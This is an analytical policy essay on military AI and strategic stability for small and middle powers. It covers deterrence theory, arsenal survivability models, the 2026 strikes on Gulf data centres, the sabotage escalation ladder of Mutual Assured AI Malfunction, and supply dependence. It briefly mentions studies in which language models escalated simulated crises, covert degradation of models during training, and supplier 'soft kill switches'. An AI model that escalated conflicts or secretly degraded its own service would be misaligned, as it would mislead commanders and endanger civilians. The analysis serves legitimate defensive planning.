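# How small states and middle powers can respond to AI's effects on strategic stability

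## Strategic stability and the states outside the great-power group

Strategic stability is a condition in which no state feels pressure to strike first or to escalate a war it does not want. The idea grew out of the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry, and most writing about it still focuses on two heavily armed rivals. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in the subject because its military uses may speed up fighting, expose hidden weapons or mislead leaders in a crisis.

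Most states have no part in great-power rivalry but would still suffer if it led to a crisis. Suppose the United States and China came close to war, with each fearing that the other's AI systems had located its missiles. Japan and Brazil could both be harmed, though they did not cause the crisis and could not end it. Japan hosts American bases that China would have reason to attack, and Brazilian manufacturers could lose their supply of chips.

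In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) found that research on advanced AI and the risk of war deals almost exclusively with great powers. They think this is too narrow even for someone who worries only about great-power war, because a smaller war can pull in great powers on opposite sides. One of their examples is India and Pakistan, which by their account now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. They do not estimate how large this risk is compared with that of a direct clash between great powers, but their argument is a reason not to treat smaller states purely as bystanders.

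### The Cold War origin

By the late 1950s, many Western politicians and writers believed that nuclear weapons on both sides had made general war close to impossible. Albert Wohlstetter (1958), at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute that advised the Air Force, objected in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that only the weapons that would survive an attack and still reach their targets can deter it. One commentator had claimed that ten American hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers could deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were kept at separate sites in extremely strong shelters, the chance of one of them surviving the attack on it would be about one in a million.

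The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack now goes by the name of second-strike capability. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that such a force has to clear. It must

- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- make the decision to retaliate and get the order through;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
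- get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
- destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

A force that fails at any one of these does not deter, however many weapons it has on paper.

The best-known form of the argument comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in *Surprise Attack and Disarmament* (1959) that a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. He illustrated this with a gunfight in the Old West. A revolver lets either man kill the other but doesn't ensure that both will die, so each has a reason to draw first and knows that the other does too. If both were sure of living long enough to return fire with steady aim, neither would have a reason to draw first.

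Counterforce means attacks aimed at an enemy's weapons, especially its nuclear forces. A weapon suited to counterforce gives an advantage to whoever uses it first, while a missile that can only devastate cities does not. Schelling therefore found missile submarines reassuring, and suggested that Americans should work hard on detecting Soviet ones while hoping that detection would prove impossible.

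He also worked through some arithmetic. Suppose a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack to deter its enemy, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the state owns $N$ missiles, the attacker must fire about $N\log_2(N/100)$ to reduce the force to 100, which is 200 against a force of 200, 800 against a force of 400, and 2,400 against a force of 800. This assumes that the attacker cannot see, between salvos, which targets it has already hit. If each attacking missile instead has a 90 per cent chance, the attacker needs only about 333 against a force of 400, fewer than the defender owns.

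Schelling warned that this model was too simple to justify an arms race, but it does show why small arsenals are fragile and why anything that helps an attacker find and hit missiles, including AI, can quickly reduce their margin of safety. A smaller nuclear power may need far fewer than 100 surviving missiles, but it also starts with a much smaller arsenal.

### First-strike, crisis and arms-race stability

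First-strike stability concerns the weapons themselves: how well they can be hidden, how hard their shelters are, and how accurate the other side's missiles are. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton 2013) describes how two Soviet missile submarines moved close to the American East Coast in August 1978, making the bombers there easier to destroy before they could take off. The United States raised the alert level at five bases and then dispersed aircraft from them.

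Crisis stability is a wider concept, and it holds when neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first for fear that the other is about to. Vulnerable weapons can upset it, but so can panic, bad advice or a misread signal. On 18 October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, China's defence minister Lin Biao put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared the Soviets were about to attack.

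Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to enlarge or improve a nuclear force out of worry that it would not survive a first strike. Early in 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer. Worry about the survival of his forces seems to have helped persuade him to order a major build-up of long-range weapons. It also contributed to his decision to place shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which made a small state with no nuclear weapons of its own the site of the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

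Writers differ on whether crisis stability and first-strike stability are the same thing. Pollack treated them as synonyms in a 2017 talk to the American Physical Society. The distinction is useful when discussing AI, because a faulty computer recommendation could worsen a crisis without making any missiles more vulnerable.

Analysts disagree about how broadly to define strategic stability. In 1990, Washington and Moscow agreed on a narrow definition, calling a situation stable when no country had a reason to launch a nuclear strike first (Trenin 2019, *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*). Acton also wants a narrow definition, tied to the fear that an adversary will use nuclear weapons first, because people who use the term loosely end up arguing about different things. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) defines the term more broadly, calling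 a situation stable if nobody needs to start or escalate a war except by deliberate choice. The broader definition is more useful for most states outside the great-power group, because an unwanted conventional war would be ruinous for the country where it was fought, even if no one used a nuclear weapon.

### Doubts about the concept

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) questions the historical basis for the idea of strategic stability. Schelling and his colleagues were thinking of the outbreak of the First World War, which they believed happened because military timetables overwhelmed politicians. Most historians now see a deliberate political process, and the essay finds little evidence that accident or surprise has been a main cause of modern wars. Acton fairly answers this kind of criticism by pointing out that advocates of stability never claimed that vulnerable weapons cause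 wars by themselves, only that they make a severe political crisis more dangerous.

A more awkward problem for smaller states is that stability between great powers can conflict with protecting their allies. The United States promised to defend Western Europe, where Soviet conventional forces were stronger. To make that promise believable, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, it needed a strategy that relied heavily on pre-emption and counterforce, which the theory of stability warns against. Schelling wrote in 1959 that if neither side's forces can be destroyed, an American threat of all-out retaliation on behalf of a third country loses credibility. He thought that a threat of limited retaliation might gain some.

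Strategists also describe a stability-instability paradox, in which smaller conflicts may become more likely once all-out nuclear war looks remote. Those conflicts tend to happen outside the great powers' own territory. A small state should want the great powers to have no incentive to strike first, but it shouldn't assume that this alone will keep it safe.

It is uncertain whether the concept of strategic stability applies beyond two superpowers. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), Schelling himself wrote that with so many countries in unequal nuclear relationships, it was hard to know how many meanings the term had.

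### What military AI covers

Horowitz defines artificial intelligence as the use of machines for tasks that people once believed required human intelligence. This definition covers several quite different military uses.

Much military AI analyses surveillance data, for example by searching satellite images, drone video or sonar recordings for a mobile missile launcher or a submarine. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort, set out to build ocean datasets and train systems to track objects better than people can. Decision-support systems recommend targets or courses of action to a commander, who still makes the choice but may defer to the system. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system trusted its mistaken identification of aircraft and fired on their own side. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human order. In cyber operations, AI can find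 and exploit flaws in an enemy's software, or help defenders repair flaws in their own before an enemy exploits them.

Support for nuclear command includes early warning, communications and planning. False warnings were a danger before machine learning. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack that was not happening, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system was wrong. An officer who had more trust in a more advanced system might believe a similar false alarm.

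Horowitz expects governments to take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces when they have less confidence in their second-strike capability. By that logic, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than the United States. He presents this as theory and says evidence on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems is still scarce.

Much of the underlying technology is civilian. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* (2018) gives the example of software that lets a delivery drone avoid obstacles, which an army could adapt for battlefield surveillance. Rich countries with modest defence budgets can therefore gain military capability from commercial investment.

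### Great powers, middle powers and small states

No agreed test separates these groups. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars usually consider some mix of material and military strength, regional influence, behaviour in international institutions and how a state describes itself. One usage in AI policy starts from the countries other than the United States and China. That makes sense for chips and models, but it leaves Russia outside the top group despite its enormous nuclear arsenal.

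For questions about AI and the risk of war, a workable definition of the great powers is the United States, China and Russia. Among all other states, a middle power has enough wealth, industry or diplomatic reach to influence some international outcomes. A small state has little of any of these, though it may matter a great deal on one issue.

France, the United Kingdom and India are hard to classify as either great powers or middle powers. France and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council, both traditional marks of a great power. Yet the *Bulletin* article groups France with Australia, Singapore and South Korea as a middle power. *Breakdown of the International Order?* (Girardi, Govaerts and colleagues, 2026) proposes an annual summit of small and middle powers and suggests inviting EU members, including France, as well as the United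 Kingdom and India.

India is the hardest of the three states to classify as a non-great power. Girardi and colleagues define small and middle powers as states that lack the material, economic or demographic capabilities of great powers, but India has the largest population in the world. Elsewhere they name India beside China as one of the rising powers that are ending American dominance. All three states count as non-great powers by a narrower criterion than prestige: each could do terrible damage in retaliation, but none sets the pace of military competition among the United States, China and Russia. India may eventually do so.

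### Four positions and five choices

A state's options depend more on its strategic position than on its size. Non-nuclear allies such as Japan and Germany rely on extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Because they rely on this protection, they have a stake in that state's decisions about AI.

A non-aligned state such as Indonesia has no such promise and has more room to deal with all sides. Some of these countries may also be what *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls technological swing states, middle powers with their own technical capacity and enough flexibility to mediate between the United States and China.

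France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but are not great powers. They can threaten retaliation themselves, but their smaller forces might not survive a first strike. Wohlstetter thought survival was especially difficult for forces based close to the enemy.

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few firms or states can perform and that others cannot quickly replicate. The Netherlands holds one because it makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan, whose statehood China disputes, holds another because it makes the chips. A chokepoint gives its holder leverage over great powers, but also gives those powers a motive to put pressure on it.

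The positions overlap. The Netherlands is a non-nuclear ally that also holds a chokepoint, and India has nuclear weapons but no great-power guarantee.

A government in any of these positions can choose some mix of five responses. It can align with a great power, giving up some freedom in exchange for protection and technology. It can hedge, keeping ties with rival powers or several suppliers so that no single one can do it too much harm. It can build defences that make an attack on it unlikely to succeed. It can use any leverage it has over things the great powers need. And it can seek limits on military AI, through treaties or more modest rules about how states use it.

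## Working out how a state is exposed

A government choosing among these responses first needs to know how military AI could bring a war to its territory or worsen one already under way. Researchers mostly discuss four pathways: better tracking of nuclear forces, faster conventional war, errors in early warning and decision support, and cyberattack. Horowitz gives arguments for and against the main fears in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

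*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 paper by Chernavskikh and Palayer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers military AI outside nuclear forces. It uses a standard division of escalation into three kinds. A state intends deliberate escalation. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental escalation comes from a mistake or an unauthorised act. A state without nuclear weapons can itself cause inadvertent escalation, for example by hitting a radar that its enemy uses to watch for nuclear attack.

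### Tracking missile launchers and submarines

A missile on a truck survives by moving. To destroy it, an attacker has to find the launcher, keep following it, pass its position to a weapon and get the weapon there before the launcher drives away. AI helps most with finding and following. Drones can watch an area for long periods, and software can combine their video with other intelligence quickly enough to track a launcher in near real time. A state that believes its rival can track all its launchers has a reason to fire early in a crisis.

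Horowitz thinks this fear understates how hard the later steps are. Locating a launcher does little good if it moves before a weapon arrives. The attacker would have to track every launcher at once, perhaps across a large country, while the other side tried to hide them. Horowitz expects most attackers would hesitate because so much could go wrong.

At sea, the fear is that networks of sensors will detect missile submarines as they pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. AI could also suggest where to search and react faster to a faint contact. Horowitz sees physical limits here too. Underwater drones are small, carry little power and communicate badly through water, and they must stay quiet for long periods. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of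 sensors. Better algorithms would not be enough without better batteries and smaller electronics.

He acknowledges that his doubts depend on how fast the technology moves. To show how far experts disagree, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to need about 45 years to do mathematical research by themselves. That forecast now looks far too slow. But progress in mathematics doesn't produce a longer-lasting battery, so the physical limits may hold longer than the limits on software.

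SIPRI expects the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear states to remain survivable in the near term, but thinks smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. This is consistent with Horowitz's conclusion.

### A calculation for small arsenals

Schelling calculated how many missiles an attacker needs. A simpler model gives the chance that an attack destroys a state's whole force. Suppose the state has $N$ launchers and the attack destroys each of them independently with probability $p$. The expected number of survivors is $N(1-p)$, and the chance that none survives is $p^N$. The last column below gives the chance that at least five survive, since a government may think one or two are too few to deter anybody.

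| Launchers | Chance of losing each one | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that at least five survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 6 | 0.08% | 76% |
| 20 | 95% | 1 | 36% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 95% | 10 | about 0.004% | 97% |

These numbers do not describe any real arsenal. If a state has 20 launchers, raising an attacker's chance of destroying each one from 70 to 95 per cent turns a force that would almost certainly survive in part into one that might be destroyed entirely. A state with 200 launchers would still have about ten left after an attack at the higher rate.

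The same facts in the second row could also frighten both sides. The owner has a 36 per cent chance of losing every launcher, and the attacker has a 64 per cent chance that at least one survives to fire back.

The model can also include Horowitz's objection if $p$ is treated as the product of three chances: that the attacker finds the launcher, that it still knows the position when the weapon arrives, and that the weapon works. If these are 50, 80 and 90 per cent, $p$ is 36 per cent. If AI then raises the chance of finding a launcher to 95 per cent and the other two stay the same, $p$ rises only to about 68 per cent, and a force of 20 would still keep about six launchers. To raise $p$ to 95 per cent, the attacker would need about a 98 per cent chance at every step. Better detection by itself is therefore unlikely to disarm even a small nuclear power, but it could do so when combined with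 faster weapons and reliable communications.

The model's weakest assumption is that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. Launchers often share a communications network, a supplier, a set of hiding places or a command post, and one failure can expose them all. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker has broken into the network that directs all 20 launchers. If it has, it destroys them all. If not, it destroys each one independently with a probability of two-thirds. Each launcher still has a 70 per cent chance of being destroyed, and the expected number of survivors is still six, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.08 per cent to about 10 per cent. That chance would also be about 10 per cent for 200 launchers on the same network, so buying more would barely reduce the risk of losing them all.

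Shared failures can also hurt the attacker. If one type of decoy fools the attacker's tracking software, or its communications go down for an hour, most of the targeted force may survive, so neither side can count on the average result.

### Faster conventional war

Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act before an opponent can respond. Horowitz describes how this speed could put pressure on nuclear decisions. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war within hours may worry that they will have no time to consider nuclear weapons, or that an attack will kill them first. They could respond by adopting launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack, before it lands, or by authorising field commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Either policy makes a false alarm more dangerous. People in a hurry also tend to rely on intuition instead of slower reasoning.

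However, he points out that nuclear planners already assume that things have gone badly and that time is short. A country that quickly loses a conventional battle still has its nuclear weapons, so deterrence need not collapse. He makes an exception for states whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because an attack on one may disable the other.

Many military systems have both nuclear and conventional roles. In SIPRI's examples, Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads, and American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has used drones with AI functions against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. In 2024, Russia added uncrewed aircraft to the aerospace attacks that its doctrine lists as possible grounds for nuclear use. Russia has not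 responded to the Ukrainian strikes with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that its threshold is higher than the doctrine implies. Even so, a smaller state's conventional campaign can now reach a great power's nuclear forces, so the smaller state's government should know which targets have a nuclear role before it approves strikes on them.

The harm that speed can do also depends on geography and on how a state stores its weapons. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so a missile from either would reach the other within minutes. But India typically stores its warheads away from its launchers in peacetime. SIPRI thinks this lowers the risk of a hasty mistake because a launch takes longer to prepare. This safeguard would weaken if India began to keep warheads and launchers together because it feared that AI had made stored warheads easier to find.

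### Early warning and decision support

An early-warning system based on machine learning would have to learn from simulated attacks, since there is no large collection of real ones. It might fail when events differ from the simulations, and an enemy could try to deceive it. Horowitz also worries that a government that trusts the software may cut the number of watch officers, leaving nobody able to question it.

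Keeping people in place does not remove the problem. Horowitz cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. People monitoring a task without help did better than people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

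Decision-support systems raise a similar issue further from the decision to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI sorts them into systems that describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. Even a description can push a commander towards escalation through what it emphasises. Predictive systems work well for a missile's impact point but much worse for intentions, such as whether a government is bluffing. SIPRI also cites a 2024 study in which large language models, given fictional crises, often chose escalatory options for reasons that their users could not inspect. Simulated crises are a weak guide to what a real government would do, but these findings are a good reason to check a model's recommendations independently.

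Horowitz first replies by appealing to military self-interest. Commanders want weapons that work, armed forces test them, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human involved in all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Good software might even make a crisis safer, since recognizing a launch faster gives leaders more time to think, and a more accurate system could help expose a false alarm.

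He reconciles the two views by arguing that trust in a technology changes over time. When a technology is new, people may trust it more than it deserves, and he expects the greatest danger then. After some failures they may trust it too little, so that officers ignore a system that correctly tells them an alarm is false. With experience, trust comes to match performance more closely. This sequence is a theory, and different armed forces may be at different stages. For a state next to a nuclear power, it is more useful to learn how well that neighbour's officers understand their own software than how advanced the software is.

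Keeping a human formally in control addresses only part of SIPRI's concern, because a president may personally make the final decision but base it on intelligence that software has selected, summarised and ranked. Allies can introduce mistakes into that intelligence. If Japan's or Poland's systems misidentified an exercise as an attack and passed the warning on, American commanders would have to judge it without knowing how the software had produced it.

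### Cyberattack

AI helps attackers find flaws in software, and AI systems are also new targets. SIPRI describes three kinds of attack on these systems. Attacks on integrity make a system reach wrong conclusions, for example through tampering with its training data. Attacks on confidentiality extract secrets from it, such as the location of a base. Attacks on availability slow it or shut it down when commanders need it.

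Nuclear escalation can begin with an attack on systems that nuclear and conventional forces share. Suppose a state uses AI to mount a sophisticated attack on a satellite that supports both, to gain an advantage in a conventional war. The victim may conclude that the attacker is trying to disable its nuclear deterrent. It can't easily determine the attacker's aim while its network is failing, and it may not have long to decide.

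Horowitz argues that awareness of these vulnerabilities is one reason for armed forces not to automate early warning fully. That offers only limited reassurance, because intruders can also blind a system that people operate. The satellite case is hypothetical, though, and no publicly known cyberattack has led to the use of nuclear weapons. A smaller state is more likely to be exposed by hosting a ground station, cable landing or data centre through which an attack on a great power would pass.

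### Who is most tempted to automate

Horowitz expects insecure nuclear powers to take more risks with AI because automation offers them speed, endurance and a way to retaliate after their leaders are dead, though it is somewhat less reliable. A government that fears losing its leaders and launchers in the first hour of a war may accept the lower reliability, while one that already trusts its submarines to survive has little to gain.

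The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, called Perimeter, during the Cold War. Accounts of it differ, and it is unclear whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to broadcast the order.

Horowitz's two examples, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, fit this reasoning. Neither has a large or varied arsenal, and both face enemies with strong conventional forces. An autocrat who distrusts his own officers may also like a system that needs fewer of them to obey a launch order.

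Russia is a difficult case for the theory because it has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, despite having an enormous arsenal. Horowitz argues that Russia feels inferior to the United States in conventional forces and so relies more on nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because almost any government that automates can be said to have felt insecure about something.

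It also helps to distinguish automating a weapon's endurance from automating the decision to fire it. An uncrewed submarine that can stay hidden for months might make a small arsenal harder to destroy and its owner calmer, provided the owner can keep control of the submarine. Automatic launch would not make the arsenal harder to destroy, and it would leave less chance to correct a false alarm.

If Horowitz is right, other states can strengthen or weaken a nuclear-armed state's temptation to automate the use of its weapons. South Korea might become much better at finding North Korean launchers and feel safer, but also give North Korea a stronger reason to automate their use. A state that acquired nuclear weapons out of fear would face the same temptation, because its first arsenal would probably be small and easy to attack.

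### Hosts of bases, sensors and data centres

States without nuclear weapons are mainly exposed through what is on their territory. Air bases are the familiar example, and sensors are a less obvious one. If Iceland, or Denmark in Greenland, hosted equipment that helped to track Russian missile submarines, Russia would have a reason to destroy it early in a war, even if the host country had done no fighting itself.

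The war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran added data centres to the list. Early on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power and storage. A strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Roughly 60 services were disrupted, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The outages reached banking, payments and delivery apps, according to Kahn (2026), *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

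In a further attack on 1 April, Iran struck an AWS facility in Bahrain and the interior ministry confirmed a fire there, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). On 21 July Iran attacked an Amazon site in Bahrain again, this time with missiles. By then, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the region, including one of Iran's own, according to Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*.

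Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that on 15 September AWS gave up on recovering data held only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of the three zones of its UAE region. Cloud providers divide a region into zones so that a fault in one does not stop the others, but the damage in Bahrain affected more than one. AWS said that most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

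On 31 March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also published a list of 18 companies whose operations in the Middle East they would treat as military targets, and told people within a kilometre of those sites to leave. Two of the companies, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and the Dubai cybersecurity provider Spire Solutions, are based in the Emirates, although Quartz describes all 18 as American. The other 16 include Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Palantir. The Guards justified the threat by saying that American technology and AI companies were central to finding and tracking the Iranian leaders whom the United States and Israel had killed.

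The claim had some basis, because the American military runs part of its computing on AWS, including some intelligence work that uses Anthropic's AI model Claude. Kahn notes, though, that outsiders don't know whether the first strikes affected any of it. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, judges it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose and highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they hosted American or Israeli military work. It suggests that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, learn what the sites supported and disrupt daily life.

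A host government may not be able to protect a data centre by keeping military work out of it, because an attacker cannot see what runs inside, and cloud companies move work between sites and do not publish lists of their clients. International law protects civilian data centres and allows attacks on dual-use ones only under certain conditions, including that the military gain outweighs the civilian harm. To rely on that protection, a government needs a way to show that a site is civilian. According to RUSI, most governments don't even know which of their essential services depend on which cloud facilities.

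The Gulf states had never explicitly endorsed this war and had privately signalled concern, according to Responsible Statecraft. But they had accepted American bases, and Goldman reports that their AI investment deals with the United States also required them to divest from equivalent Chinese technology. Both decisions tied them more closely to one side. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, extends the point to any middle power that runs its own military AI on the same companies' infrastructure, which one side in the war has named as a target and the other has built into its armed forces. This danger is separate from the risk that a foreign supplier cuts off access.

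How much the strikes achieved is open to dispute. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, thinks that they did not end the region's AI ambitions and that Iran failed in its aim. He wrote in May, before the July attack and before AWS admitted the permanent losses. Goldman later found that Gulf governments remained committed, but that insurance costs were rising and some investors were hesitating.

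The episode is also only weak evidence that AI makes war more likely, because the war had other causes and Iran hit refineries and oil exports as well. But it does show that computing for AI can change which countries get hit and what they lose.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf during a war that was already under way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states might also attack data centres to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built it and kept control might be able to dominate its rivals, and a country that lost control might endanger everyone, so rivals would have a reason to sabotage the project in either case. If every government expects sabotage, none should make an all-out attempt to build superintelligence.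 The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of steps that states could take to sabotage a rival's AI project. It starts with spying, then moves to covert interference, such as bribing insiders or quietly degrading a model while it trains. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

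They also argue that defending data centres is impractical because hypersonic missiles can reach any that are above ground. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that governments make the escalation ladder clear to each other, allow inspections, place large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them.

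One serious objection is that rivals may not see enough to time sabotage correctly. They have to act before a project succeeds, but governments may disagree about how close it is, and an important advance may be an idea that no satellite can photograph. A rival could strike too late or attack a harmless project.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails because Schelling's stable balance rests on weapons that can survive an attack, whereas MAIM requires the AI project to remain vulnerable. A rival can stop the project only before it succeeds, which gives the rival a reason to act early. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

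Secrecy and deterrence are in tension. Proponents of covert sabotage favour it because training runs are unpredictable and a failure may look like an ordinary fault. But a government that blames a fault has learned nothing about its rival's resolve. An open attack would show that resolve clearly, but it might start the war that everyone wanted to avoid, especially if the data centre were in a nuclear-armed state.

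Finally, sabotage may only cause delay, since developers can keep copies of a model and start again elsewhere. The Gulf strikes partly support both sides of this argument. Drones disabled large data centres, as MAIM assumes, but most AWS customers moved their work elsewhere. Training a frontier model requires a great many advanced chips working together, so it would be harder to move than a bank's records.

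For a host state, the main worry is that a rival would rather attack its territory than the developer's home country. Bombing an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi might look less dangerous to the attacker than bombing one in the United States, which would mean attacking a nuclear power directly. The United States could still retaliate in either case. The Emirates could face this problem because the planned Stargate campus there would be the largest AI facility outside the United States.

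Some of the proposed safeguards also work poorly for small states. Bahrain and Singapore have no room to build data centres far from a city. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centres, which would make sense as protection against drones. By the logic of MAIM, however, a rival might see the construction as a sign that someone planned to finish a dangerous AI project while protected from attack. A host could reduce that suspicion by letting outsiders verify that a site serves ordinary customers, but only if it had secured inspection rights from the operator before construction.

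Chip factories are also on the list of sabotage targets, so Taiwan and other places whose industries supply frontier AI are exposed even if nobody trains a frontier model there.

### An exposure checklist

Every government can begin by listing which data centres each essential service runs on, who owns those centres, where the backups are and whether the law allows the data to leave the country. The next questions depend on the state's position.

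- Non-nuclear allies, such as Japan and Germany, need to know which bases, sensors and computing sites on their territory support a patron's operations, and which of them an enemy would want to destroy first. They should also trace how their own warnings reach the patron's commanders, and check whether their target lists include anything with a nuclear role.
- Non-aligned states, such as Indonesia, should ask whether foreign-owned sites on their soil could make them look like a participant in someone else's war. They also need to know whether both sides in a likely conflict use the same cloud provider, and how they would prove that a site is civilian.
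- Nuclear-armed states below great-power rank, such as Pakistan and the United Kingdom, should look for any single failure that could expose or silence most of their force. They should know how long a warning leaves them to decide, and what a frightened rival would do if their own tracking improved.
- Holders of a chokepoint, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, should identify the factories, suppliers and staff whose loss would stop production. They need to estimate how long a repair would take, and which great power would gain from sabotage if it could no longer buy the product itself.

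## Choosing whose AI to depend on

A country can lose the use of its computing without being attacked if a foreign supplier stops serving it or the supplier's home government orders a halt. Few states can avoid this risk, because so much of the world's AI comes from the United States and China. Gupta quotes an estimate that these two countries control 90 per cent of global computing power and employ 70 per cent of the top machine-learning researchers.

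### Auditing the stack

An AI system needs chips, data centres, cloud services, a model, data and applications, which together make up the AI stack. For each layer, a government can ask who could cut it off, who could secretly make it worse, who could look inside it, and how long a replacement would take. It should also ask how long it could keep operating without that layer. The times below are rough judgements and would differ between an air force and a tax office.

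| Layer | Who could cut it off | How they could degrade or inspect it | When a cut would hurt | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designer, manufacturer, exporting government | Late deliveries, withheld software updates | After months or years | Months to buy weaker ones, a decade or more to make them |
| Data centres | Owner, host government, an attacker | Power limits, physical access | At once | One to three years |
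| Cloud services | Provider and its home government | Slower service, legal demands for data | At once | Weeks for a simple service, a year or more for a complex one |
| Hosted model | Developer and its home government | A weaker version, stored records of questions | At once | Hours to switch, weeks to retest |
| Data, such as satellite images | Private firms, allied agencies | Delays, gaps, lower resolution | Within days | Years to launch satellites |
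| Applications, such as targeting software | Contractor and its home government | Withheld updates, remote diagnostics | Within weeks or months | Years |

Losing one part of an AI system often does harm sooner than losing another part that takes longer to replace. Most states could never build an advanced chip factory, but the chips they have already installed would keep working through an embargo. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so a state can lose access to it within minutes, though a rival's model might take over the same day. A government therefore needs spare chips in case of an embargo and a tested substitute for any hosted model it relies on.

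Degraded service is harder to notice than a cutoff. A supplier could slow an AI system's answers, lower its accuracy or substitute an older version, and then deny having done so. Gupta calls this a soft kill switch and gives the example of a 200-millisecond delay in a targeting system. A delay that short might matter when shooting down a missile, but would hardly matter to a staff officer reading a summary.

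A ministry can check whether a model has become less accurate by regularly testing it on a private set of questions. Suppose the model normally gets 90 per cent of them right, and a change by the supplier lowers this to 85 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the ministry would need about 700 questions in each round of testing. It could use fewer if it asked the same questions every time. The tests would not show whether the drop came from sabotage or from a mistake in an update.

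A state that uses foreign AI may expose its data to the supplier's government. The American CLOUD Act lets US authorities compel American companies to hand over data wherever they store it, so keeping data at home does not protect it if an American company runs the data centre. China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese firms to cooperate with the security services. Requests to an AI model can be as revealing as files, since a defence ministry's requests during a crisis would show what it was worried about. Suppliers may keep these requests. Anthropic, for example, keeps customers' data from its model Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse.

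### Starlink, satellite images and fighter software

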